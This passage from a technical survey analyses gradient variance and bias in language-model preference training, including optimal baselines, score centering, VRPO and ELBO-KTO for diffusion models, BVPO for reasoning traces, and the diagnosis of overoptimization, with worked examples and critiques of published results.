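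$$\text{one response:}\quad f(y,y')\,s(y) \qquad\qquad \text{both responses:}\quad \tfrac12 f(y,y')\,\big[s(y)-s(y')\big].$$

Calandriello and colleagues prove that updating both responses has no more variance than updating one if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(y,y')^2\; s(y)\cdot s(y')\big] \ge 0.$$

The proof sets $X_1=f\,s(y)$ and $X_2=-f\,s(y')$. These have the same distribution, and the paired step is their average, so its variance is $\tfrac12[\mathrm{Var}(X_1)+\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)]$. The covariance equals $-\mathbb{E}[f^2\,s(y)\cdot s(y')]-\|\mathbb{E}[X_1]\|^2$, so the condition makes it nonpositive.

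The same formula gives a stronger result than the proposition. Pairing at least halves the variance when the covariance is zero or negative. Pairing never increases the variance, whether or not the condition holds, because the covariance of two quantities with equal variances can't exceed that variance.

The running example fails the condition. Raising the probability of one response lowers that of the others, and the scores of any two different responses have an inner product of −1/3. Pairing still reduces the relative noise from 3.0 to 2.0. In a neural network, responses that share wording may have scores that point partly in the same direction, in which case the subtraction removes their common part. Pairing requires a second backward pass because the gradient flows through both responses.

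### The variance-optimal baseline

Papers often state that the mean reward is the baseline that minimizes gradient variance, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) does. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by assuming that the score and the reward are unrelated. Taken literally, this assumption would make the policy gradient zero, because the gradient is the covariance between the two.

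Without the assumption, a single on-policy response gives an estimate with variance

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R(y)-b)^2\,\|s(y)\|^2\big] - \|\nabla J\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde R(y)\,\|s(y)\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|s(y)\|^2} = \mathbb{E}[\tilde R] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\tilde R,\|s\|^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2}.$$

The optimal baseline is thus an average of rewards, weighted by the squared length of each response's score. Han and Hu give this formula for rewards without a KL penalty and trace it to Greensmith and colleagues (2004). The optimal baseline equals the mean reward only when reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the score, as at the uniform start of the running example, where all scores are equally long.

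The difference can be large on hard prompts. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the policy gives the right one 10% of the time. The right answer has reward 1 and the wrong one has reward 0. The right answer's score has squared length 1.62, against 0.02 for the wrong answer's. The optimal baseline is 0.9, although the mean reward is 0.1. With a baseline of 0.9, both answers produce the same step, (0.09, −0.09), so the variance is zero. With the mean reward as the baseline, the relative noise of one response is 7.1. Zero variance is possible here only because, with two answers, the policy can move along only one direction.

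For text, Han and Hu argue that the squared norm of the score grows with response length and that longer responses tend to earn higher rewards, so the best baseline would lie above the mean reward. They support this with theory alone. The gain may be modest. If half the responses are right and their squared score norm is twice that of the wrong ones, the optimal baseline is 0.67 instead of 0.5, and it reduces the average squared step by 11%. If the squared norm is three times as large, the reduction is 25%. On tasks where wrong answers run longer, the best baseline is below the mean. The best baseline also differs from prompt to prompt, so training must estimate it from several responses, and the estimation error can cancel the gain.

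### When the average score is not zero

All of these baselines rely on the score averaging to zero over the samples. Large training systems break this assumption even when training is meant to be on-policy, because one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because of rounding, compressed weights or a delay in copying new weights from one to the other.

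Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out the consequences for each token. Let $q$ be the generating program's distribution over the next token, $s_t$ the score of the sampled token, and $\bar s$ the average of that score under $q$. The average update at a given point in the text is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s_t] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,\,s_t)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

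A baseline that is too low makes the model drift toward its training data, which here come from the generating program. The error compounds because the system copies the updated weights back to that program, which reintroduces the same distortion. If the generating program were fixed, training would converge and the drift would do little harm. A group-mean baseline reduces the drift but doesn't remove it. Subtracting the group mean makes the rewards average to zero over a group, but not at each point in the text, because some openings lead to higher rewards on average than others.

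Score centering replaces $s_t$ with $s_t-\bar s$, which removes the drift exactly. The method is practical because $\bar s$ is a sum over the vocabulary, and storing only the 128 most likely tokens worked as well as storing all of them. Marek and Ryabinin call it "a bias correction rather than a variance reduction".

One experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics while using progressively coarser arithmetic in the program that generated its responses. With mild compression, plain policy gradient was stable and reached 58% training accuracy. With stronger compression, it collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%. A separate test used a smaller model and updated the generating program's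 weights only every 64 steps. Combining score centering with importance sampling worked best there. The mismatch between the generating program and the model being trained was deliberately severe, to stand in for much longer runs with a milder mismatch.

Han and Hu show that centering the scores is redundant when each response has a single importance weight and the baseline is the group mean. The reward deviations then add up to zero, so subtracting the same vector from every score doesn't change the gradient estimate. Pairwise losses have the same property, because a vector common to both scores cancels in $g$. With clipped weights on individual tokens, the average score varies across positions in the text and no longer cancels. Omitting centering then adds a bias equal to the covariance between the reward and the sum of these averages.

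Marek and Ryabinin also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with small random errors in the weights used to generate responses. In online training, rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable and group-centered rewards the most stable. On fixed offline data, only rewards of 1 and 0 were stable. A constant shift in the reward therefore determined whether training was stable, even though in on-policy theory it does not change the expected gradient.

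That experiment doesn't test exact on-policy sampling, but even then, the variance of a step doesn't determine how training proceeds. At the uniform start of the running example, baselines of 0.83 and 2.83 give the same mean step and the same variance. But if the first sample is B and the learning rate is 1, the lower baseline raises B's probability to 62%, so the next sample will probably be B again, whereas the higher baseline lowers it to 18%.

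### Selecting prompts by preference variance

Another way to reduce noise is to choose the data. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, rank prompts by preference variance, the variance of $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$ over pairs of responses to the prompt. It is zero when every pair is an even match and can't exceed 0.25. They bound the length of a prompt's average DPO gradient by

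$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\| \le C\cdot(\text{preference variance})^{1/3},$$

where $C$ grows with $\beta$, the maximum response length and the sensitivity of the model's outputs to its parameters. The proof separates pairs by how close their preference is to 50%. Near-even pairs have almost equal weights, so their score differences nearly cancel on average, and Chebyshev's inequality limits how common the other pairs can be.

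The theorem uses the preferences that the policy itself implies, and its proof draws the chosen and rejected responses independently, with no label to tell them apart. At the start of training every implied preference is 50%, so the bound says that the gradient is zero, but DPO's average first step in the running example is not. The intuition survives if we use the true preferences instead. At the reference policy the average step is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[(p-\tfrac12)\,g]$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its length to

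$$\beta\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\tfrac12)^2\big]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2}.$$

The expectation under the first root is the preference variance under the true preferences, which a good reward model can estimate.

Guo and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained on half of the prompts.

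| Model and prompts | Highest preference variance | Random | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The order is the same in every row, but the standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so the UltraFeedback differences could be due to chance. Selecting by preference variance also beat selecting by the largest reward gap by 0.4 to 2.1 points in all six comparisons on two other datasets.

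Guo and colleagues ran another test with UltraFeedback's original labels. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. Part of the gain could come from shorter training, because the test had no random 10% of prompts as a control. Guo and colleagues call these labels human annotations, but *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset's preferences as derived from GPT-4 scores.

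The bound limits the average gradient, which can be small without being noisy. With RLOO, nearly tied responses produce small steps as well as a small average, and the relative noise stays at 2.0. With DPO and random labels, every pair has the same weight at the start, $\beta/2$, so nearly tied responses produce full-sized steps in almost random directions. DPO's relative noise therefore reaches 1,030 when the example's rewards are ten times smaller. Dropping such prompts can remove a lot of noise, which is visible in the label part of the variance but not in the bound.

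Label noise also can't explain the results in the table, because the reward model always marked its higher-scoring response as chosen. A more likely reason is that a reward model makes fewer ranking mistakes when the gap between the two scores is large.

### Ordering the data by difficulty

Li and colleagues keep all the data but present it in stages, from easy to hard. They split DPO's gradient variance approximately into

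$$\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]\,\mathrm{Var}(w),$$

where $g$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. They attribute the variance of $g$ mainly to complex prompts and the variance of the weight $w$ to pairs of similar quality. The second attribution is doubtful. They argue that an implicit reward difference near zero makes the weight swing between its extremes, but the sigmoid is close to ½ there, so the weight barely changes. At the start of training all weights are equal, and the label noise is entirely in $g$.

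They measure prompt complexity by how much ten sampled responses differ in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to another language model. The variance of the gradient's length was 2.7 to 3.2 times higher for the most complex third of prompts than for the simplest third. It was also 1.7 to 2.0 times higher for pairs with high "pairwise distinguishability" than for pairs with low. If distinguishability is the gap in quality scores, this result contradicts their theory, which predicts more noise for similar responses. But if "high" refers to their difficulty ranking, which puts the most similar pairs last, the result supports the theory.

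The variance of a gradient's length can also miss most of the noise. In the running example, every first DPO step on two different responses has length 0.35, so the variance of the length is zero, even though the relative noise is 12.3.

The curriculum did improve the trained models. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback.

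| Order of the training data | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.2% |
| Stages with randomly assigned pairs | 34.5% |
| Stages by similarity of the responses | 38.5% |
| Stages by similarity and prompt complexity | 41.2% |
| The same grid, with the next stage chosen by recent progress | 41.8% |

Standard deviations over five seeds were 0.7 to 1.1 points. The random stages show that dividing training into stages does not explain the gain, so the order matters. But these scores do not show that lower variance is the reason. A stage of easy pairs also has a different average gradient from the full dataset, so a curriculum changes the direction of the early steps as well as their noise.

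## Handling log-probabilities that must be estimated

An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, so it can compute a response's log-probability exactly by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. But a diffusion language model can fill in the tokens in many different orders, and a reasoning model can reach the same answer through many hidden reasoning traces. In both cases, the probability is a sum over too many paths to enumerate, so training has to estimate it from a few samples. The sampling noise adds variance to the gradient, and because preference losses are nonlinear, it also adds bias.

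### How noise in the margin becomes bias

Let $\hat\Delta$ be an unbiased estimate, with variance $v$, of the implicit reward difference $\Delta$, or margin. For a smooth loss $f$, a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat\Delta)] \approx f(\Delta) + \tfrac12 f''(\Delta)\,v.$$

Noise in the estimated log-probabilities biases the loss through the same Jensen effect that biases an estimated $\log Z$. The curvature of DPO's loss in the margin $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)\sigma(-\Delta)$, which equals ¼ at $\Delta=0$. Zero-mean noise in the margin with variance $v=1$ therefore raises the expected loss there by about 0.125 (0.113 if the noise is exactly Gaussian).

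Training follows the gradient, so bias in the pair weight matters more than bias in the loss value. At a margin of 2, noise with variance 1 raises DPO's average weight (without the factor $\beta$) from about 0.12 to 0.16. At a margin of −2, it lowers the average weight from 0.88 to 0.84. Noise therefore moves the average weight toward ½, giving well-fitted pairs too much weight and misranked pairs too little.

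This produces target bias. Averaged over the label, DPO's step is zero when the average of $\sigma(\hat\Delta)$ equals the true preference $p$. Noise flattens the average sigmoid, so the margin has to overshoot its correct value for the average to reach $p$, by nearly 20% when $v=1$. In the three-response example, DPO would settle at about (0.75, 0.23, 0.02) instead of the target policy, (0.705, 0.260, 0.035). This calculation assumes that the noise level stays fixed as the policy changes. In practice, it depends on the parameters, so training can also lower the loss by making the estimate less noisy, which is unrelated to preferences.

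The pair weights in IPO and the squared loss on reward differences are linear, so noise with mean zero averages out in them. However, training code usually computes the weight and the score difference from the same random draws, which correlates their errors and adds a term to the average step that reduces $v$. Using separate draws for each would remove this term.

### The lower bound used for diffusion models

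A masked diffusion model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens. To generate a response, it starts with every token masked and reveals them step by step. If it reveals one token at a time in random order, the probability of a response is the average of its probabilities over all possible orders. Training replaces the logarithm of this average with the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$B_\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log\pi(y_i\mid\text{visible tokens})\right] \le \log\pi(y).$$

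Here $L$ is the length of the response and $l$ is a random number of tokens to hide, from 1 to $L$. Each draw of $l$ and of the hidden positions gives an unbiased estimate of $B_\pi(y)$ and requires one pass through the model.

More draws make the estimate of the bound more accurate, but they do not close the gap between the bound and the log-probability. Suppose a model gives a two-token response a probability of 0.4 if it reveals the first token first, and 0.1 if it reveals the second token first. The true probability is the average, 0.25. The bound averages the logarithms instead, which gives log 0.2. If training changes the two probabilities to 0.49 and 0.01, the bound falls to log 0.07, even though the true probability is still 0.25.

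DPO subtracts the reference policy's bound from the trained policy's. The gaps between these bounds and the true log-probabilities cancel at the start of training, when the policies are identical, but they can differ later.

### VRPO: reducing the noise in the margin

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, propose variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), which uses DPO with the estimated margin

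$$\hat\Delta = \beta\big[\hat B_\pi(y_w)-\hat B_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big] - \beta\big[\hat B_\pi(y_l)-\hat B_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big].$$

Their first lemma separates the error of the estimated loss into the variance from sampling preference pairs, which all preference losses share, and the bias and variance from estimating the margin. They then bound the margin's contribution for a batch of one pair:

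$$|\text{bias}| \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)}\Big], \qquad \text{variance} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)\big].$$

The bounds hold because DPO's loss never changes by more than the margin does. The first bound is loose when the variance is small. The loss's second derivative is at most ¼, so the bias is also at most $\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)/8$. For a variance of 0.01, this gives 0.00125, while the published bound gives 0.1.

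The gradient has two sources of noise, the pair weight and the gradient of the margin that it multiplies. In the bounds by Zhu and colleagues, the bias depends only on noise in the weight, because noise in the margin's gradient averages to zero when the weight is fixed. Reducing noise in the margin, which determines the weight, is therefore enough to control the bias, but the variance depends on both sources.

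VRPO has three remedies, none of which biases the estimate of the margin:

1. **Draw more samples.** The variance of each estimated bound falls in proportion to the number of draws, $n$, but the cost of training rises in the same proportion.
2. **Use a new masking level for each draw.** With $n_t$ masking levels (called timesteps) and $n_m$ masks at each level, the variance is $V_t/n_t + V_m/(n_t n_m)$. For a fixed total $n=n_t n_m$, it is lowest with one mask per timestep.
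3. **Share the draws between the policy and the reference.** If both models see the same masked text, their errors are positively correlated and partly cancel in the difference. At the start of training they cancel completely.

Sharing draws, the third remedy, makes the pair weight less noisy but cannot reduce the noise in the margin's gradient, because the fixed reference does not appear in that gradient.

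The ablation trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, with $\beta=0.2$. The table includes accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Timesteps × masks | Shared draws | Variance of margin | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
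| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

With separate draws, the variance of the margin is about 1,000 times higher, but the variance of the gradient is only four times higher. A margin variance of 2,184 corresponds to a typical error of about 117 in each of the four log-probabilities, if all four are equally noisy. With that much noise, the average pair weight at a margin of 2 would be about 0.48 instead of 0.12, so the loss would barely depend on how well the policy fits a pair.

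Even so, GSM8K accuracy fell by less than a point and the Arena-Hard score rose. Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate draws help by exposing the model to more varied data. Another possible reason is that margins stay small in a single pass over the data with a low learning rate, so a weight near ½ is roughly correct.

The variance figures are approximate. Using four timesteps instead of one should cut the margin's variance exactly fourfold for a given policy, but the measured drop is 20-fold. The gradient figures come from a single layer of the network.

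The final model, LLaDA 1.5, was trained with eight draws and 350,000 preference pairs. It improved on LLaDA from 78.6 to 83.3 on GSM8K, from 49.4 to 52.4 on HumanEval and from 10.0 to 14.3 on Arena-Hard, but fell from 37.0 to 35.7 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Variance reduction accounts for only part of the gains, because the version with one draw gained 1.5 of the 4.7 points on GSM8K and 3.5 of the 4.3 on Arena-Hard from the preference data and DPO itself. With eight draws, preference training took about eight times as much compute, but still less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining.

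### When the bound drifts from the log-probability

Later projects adopted parts of this recipe. *DIFFA-2* (2026) applies VRPO with four shared draws to an audio model. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) scales diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters and runs DPO with an ELBO on 1.5 million pairs. These projects show that the approach is practical, but they do not show how much the variance reduction contributes.

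A more serious objection concerns the bound itself. Zhu and colleagues argue that the gap is negligible for a well-trained model. *Read the Trace, Steer the Path* (2026) calls it the "structural" weakness that remains in VRPO. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, argue that the gap can grow during reinforcement learning even if it starts near zero. Write the bound as

$$B_\pi(y) = \log\pi(y) - G_\pi(y),$$

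where $G_\pi(y)\ge0$ is the gap. At $G_\pi=0$ the gap is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the bound has the same gradient as the log-probability. Once the gap opens, part of each update goes into changing the gap. Training can then lower the bound on a bad response by widening the gap, as in the two-token example, without making the response less likely.

Their remedy adds a term that raises the bound on the model's own current responses, which keeps the gap small for responses the policy is likely to generate. In their experiments on mathematics, puzzles and robot control, this made training more stable and increased the reward. The experiments used online policy gradient methods, so they do not show how large the problem is for VRPO. VRPO could fail in the same way, because DPO lowers the bound on every rejected response.

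*SPG* (2025) uses an upper bound for responses with negative rewards, since lowering an upper bound limits how probable the response can be. It estimates this bound by taking the logarithm of a sampled average, which brings back the Jensen bias. A looser upper bound avoids this bias but performed worse in the paper's experiments. Jiang and colleagues object that even an objective with the right optimum can give misleading gradients during training if its bounds are not tight.

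A policy's estimated log-ratio for a response may be large mainly because of sampling noise. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore uses rewards from an automatic verifier to set how large the log-ratio should be.

Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoid the estimate during preference training in *AR-MAP*. They run ordinary DPO on an autoregressive model, then add a multiple of the resulting weight change to a diffusion model descended from the same base. They choose the multiple by checking how often the merged model assigns the chosen response a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. They report a better average than VRPO over six tasks, but the method requires an autoregressive relative with the same architecture.

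### Unpaired feedback for diffusion models

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses instead of comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on such labels, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang et al., 2025) adapts it to diffusion models as ELBO-KTO. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) presents ELBO-KTO alongside VRPO as a way to reduce the need for costly preference pairs.

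Let $\hat r(y) = \beta[\hat B_\pi(y)-\hat B_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ be the estimated implicit reward. The loss for one response is

$$\lambda\Big[1-\sigma\big(\pm(\hat r(y)-b)\big)\Big],$$

with a plus sign for a good response and a minus sign for a bad one. The constant $\lambda$ can differ between the two labels. KTO uses an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference as the baseline $b$. That would be expensive for a diffusion model, so ELBO-KTO uses the mean of $\hat r$ over the batch.

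Each example requires only one response, which halves the number of passes compared with DPO. But without a second response, the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels. Subtracting a batch mean cannot remove it, because the mean is the same for every prompt.

KTO also follows a different objective from DPO. The sigmoid has the same slope on both sides of zero, so good and bad labels on a response push its implicit reward in opposite directions with equal strength, apart from $\lambda$. If the two values of $\lambda$ are equal, KTO pushes the reward up whenever more than half of the labels are good. This push weakens as the reward grows but never changes sign, so KTO treats a response with 51% good labels much like one with 99%, as SLiC does with pairs.

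Jindal and colleagues derive bounds of the same form as VRPO's, with the variance of $\hat r-b$ in place of the variance of the margin. They therefore use the same variance reduction, with four or eight draws. They also prove that the batch mean minimizes the variance of $\hat r-b$ among baselines $b$ that are constant within a batch.

Subtracting the batch mean as a baseline raised the win rate against the original LLaDA from 55.5% to 64.8%, from 60.6% to 65.9%, and from 57.4% to 64.7% in three settings. Most of the gain more likely comes from keeping the scores near the steep part of the sigmoid, where the gradient is not close to zero, than from reducing variance. If the errors are independent across responses, subtracting the mean of a batch of eight removes only an eighth of the variance.

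| Model or response | Win rate, kto-mix-14k | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| The dataset's good responses | 70.1% | 61.6% |

These win rates, judged by GPT-4o-mini against the original LLaDA, do not show that unpaired training is better than VRPO. ELBO-KTO trained on data from the same source as the test prompts, whereas LLaDA 1.5 trained on a different collection of pairs. The UltraFeedback half of the comparison would be easy to make fair, because its labels came from splitting pairs and VRPO could train on the original pairs.

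### BVPO: averaging over hidden reasoning

A reasoning model writes a trace $r$ before its answer $y$, and the probability of the answer is

$$\pi(y) = \sum_r \pi(r)\,\pi(y\mid r).$$

If a judge sees only the answers, DPO should compare these totals. In practice, it uses the joint probability $\pi(r,y)$ of the answer and the one trace that came with it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, argue that this makes the gradient very noisy. Their method, bias-variance optimized preference optimization (BVPO), mixes two gradients:

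$$g_c = \alpha\,g_t + (1-\alpha)\,g_e.$$

The trace-based gradient $g_t$ comes from ordinary DPO on traces and answers. The trace-free gradient $g_e$ comes from DPO on pairs of answers that the model gives directly when it receives an empty trace.

The trace-based gradient is unbiased at the start of training, if we take the answers as given. The gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ is the average of $\nabla\log\pi(r,y)$ over the traces $r$ by which the model reaches $y$, and the traces in the data are samples from that distribution because the policy still equals the reference that generated them. Once the policy moves away from the reference, the traces no longer follow the policy's distribution, and the margin also contains their log-ratios, which add noise and bias.

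The trace-free gradient has no noise from trace sampling, but it is biased because it trains the model to answer without reasoning. For fixed data, mixing multiplies the variance from trace sampling by $\alpha^2$. The best $\alpha$ minimizes the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. If $g_t$ is unbiased and the errors of the two gradients are uncorrelated, the general formula that Zhu and colleagues derive reduces to

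$$\alpha^* = \frac{V_e+\|b_e\|^2}{V_t+V_e+\|b_e\|^2},$$

where $V_t$ and $V_e$ are the two variances and $b_e$ is the bias of $g_e$. They prove that the mixture with the best $\alpha$ has an error no larger than that of either gradient alone. The theorem requires only finite means and variances, but computing $\alpha^*$ requires the biases, and these depend on the true gradient that nobody can compute. The experiments therefore set $\alpha=0.5$, to which the guarantee does not apply.

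The best weight also depends on the batch size. Suppose $V_t=9$, $V_e=1$ and $\|b_e\|^2=2$ for a single pair.

| Pairs per batch | Best α | Error at best α | Error at α = 0.5 | Error of $g_t$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| 128 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

A larger batch reduces the variance but not the bias, so with 128 pairs, the batch size in the experiments, an equal mixture would be about seven times worse than $g_t$ alone. This example shows that noisy traces do not by themselves justify an equal mixture. It does not show that BVPO has this problem, because the actual variances and biases are unknown.

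Zhu and colleagues also connect the error to convergence. For a smooth loss and a small enough learning rate, the bound on how close stochastic gradient descent gets to a stationary point has a floor equal to the squared bias plus the variance times a factor, which is the learning rate times the smoothness constant. If this factor is 1, the $\alpha$ that minimizes the mean squared error also minimizes the floor. At lower learning rates, variance matters less, so the best mixture contains more of $g_t$.

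BVPO was tested on three DeepSeek reasoning models, using UltraFeedback prompts and a reward model that scored only the final answers. The second column shows how many times larger the variance of the log-probability was with traces than without.

| Model | Variance ratio | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, BVPO | Mathematics, DPO | Mathematics, BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 10.2 | 19.1 | 24.2 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
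| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 3.7 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 47.8 | 48.7 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 1.2 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 75.2 | 76.1 |

BVPO beat DPO on every model, and its lead on Arena-Hard was largest for the model where traces added the most noise. But three models are too few to establish this pattern, and the ratios measure log-probabilities rather than gradients.

The extra data could also explain the gains. With $\alpha=0.5$, BVPO is ordinary DPO on the two sets of pairs pooled together, up to a constant factor, so it trains on twice as many pairs as the DPO baseline. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model fit this explanation better. Traces barely increased its noise, yet with reasoning turned off it scored 65.2 on Arena-Hard before either method, 61.6 after DPO, and 66.8 after BVPO. Training directly on answers without traces would produce such a gain even if variance played no role. A run on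 the trace-free pairs alone and a DPO run with twice as many ordinary pairs would separate the two explanations, but the experiments include neither.

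## Diagnosing overoptimization

Overoptimization means that a model's true quality falls while its training objective keeps improving. A biased or noisy gradient estimator can contribute, and a better estimator helps with that. Data containing too little information about the responses the trained model writes can also contribute, and fixing this usually requires different data or a more conservative objective.

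### Quality rises and then falls

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) provided the foundational evidence of overoptimization with direct losses in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$. They then used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

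The curves roughly follow a formula that Gao and others found for reinforcement learning against a reward model. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the win rate is close to $d\,(a-b\log d)$ for constants $a$ and $b$. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact formula.

The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. Models trained with IPO declined less than those trained with the other losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters they showed little or no decline. They also reached lower KL divergences at the same $\beta$, but this is partly a difference of scale. The paper writes IPO as $(\Delta-1)^2$, which penalizes movement near the reference about twice as strongly as DPO at the same $\beta$.

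For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards at ranking pairs predicted the win rate. Penalizing long responses didn't eliminate the decline in win rate. The win rate initially rose during training even as the chosen responses became less likely, so a drop in their likelihood alone doesn't indicate overoptimization.

### How the pair weights affect the decline

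The weight DPO gives a pair shrinks as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches zero. SLiC's weight is zero beyond its margin, and IPO's changes sign at its margin. If every label for a pair agrees and each response has its own logit, $\Delta$ under DPO eventually grows like the logarithm of training time, so doubling the number of steps adds about 0.69 to $\Delta$. At $\beta=0.01$, this multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by about $e^{69}$.

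The three-response example shows the effect on quality. Suppose a judge compares each pair once, and training reuses those three labels until it converges. A wins both of its comparisons only 51% of the time. The table shows $J$ under the true rewards, averaged over all possible sets of labels, with $\beta=0.5$.

| Policy | Average true $J$ |
|---|---|
| Uniform reference | 1.833 |
| DPO at its best point during training | 1.936 |
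| DPO at the end | 1.720 |
| SLiC at the end | 1.861 |
| IPO at the end | 1.932 |
| Target policy | 2.125 |

DPO first improves on the reference but then ends below it, while IPO stops close to DPO's best point. All the responses are in the data and each pair appears equally often, so DPO's decline comes from treating single labels as certain. In this example, the average reward keeps rising, to 2.18, but $J$ falls because the KL penalty rises by more.

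The example fits IPO's advantage in the experiments. It also suggests that SLiC should do better than DPO, but Rafailov and colleagues found that the two performed similarly. Limiting the margin on the training pairs is therefore not enough to prevent overoptimization.

None of these losses constrains responses that are missing from the data, such as C when the dataset compares only A with B. Rafailov and colleagues observed the consequence in a small recurrent network that chooses among three actions at each step. They fine-tuned it on one sequence and then trained it on a single comparison between that sequence and another. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison.

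### Three causes and a test for each

Overoptimization can come from too few comparisons, from target bias due to off-policy data, or from missing coverage. Each cause can be tested by changing the data in a different way.

| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Add comparisons from the same source | The peak is higher and comes at a larger KL divergence |
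| Target bias | Change how often each pair appears, with many labels per pair | The final policy ranks the responses differently |
| Missing coverage | Have a judge compare responses the current policy has just written | Implicit rewards rank held-out old pairs well but new pairs badly |

The first test can't fully separate label noise from poor coverage, because new comparisons also add new responses, which improve coverage. Collecting more labels for the existing pairs isolates the effect of label noise.

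If quality declines during the first pass through the data, memorized labels are unlikely to be the cause. Each step uses pairs that are new to the model, so on average it follows the gradient of the population loss. Sampling error then mainly adds noise to the steps. If larger batches or a lower learning rate produce the same curve of quality against KL divergence, gradient variance is not the main cause of the decline.

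Off-policy data also weaken the penalty meant to limit drift from the reference policy. Tang and colleagues show that, near the reference, direct losses limit drift through a squared log-ratio term. The gradient of this term is proportional to that of the KL divergence only on samples from the current policy.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, measured the mismatch between the two gradients on a problem with four possible responses. The gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when $\beta$ was large, but their alignment dropped quickly as $\beta$ fell, and they could point in opposing directions. This mismatch is gradient bias in the penalty, and it becomes target bias only when no available policy fits all the pairs.

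### The limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, each response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $s$ and suits a given prompt with probability $p$. A policy learns from $M$ comparisons and may diverge from the reference by at most $K$ in KL divergence. Its average gain in reward is then at most

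$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

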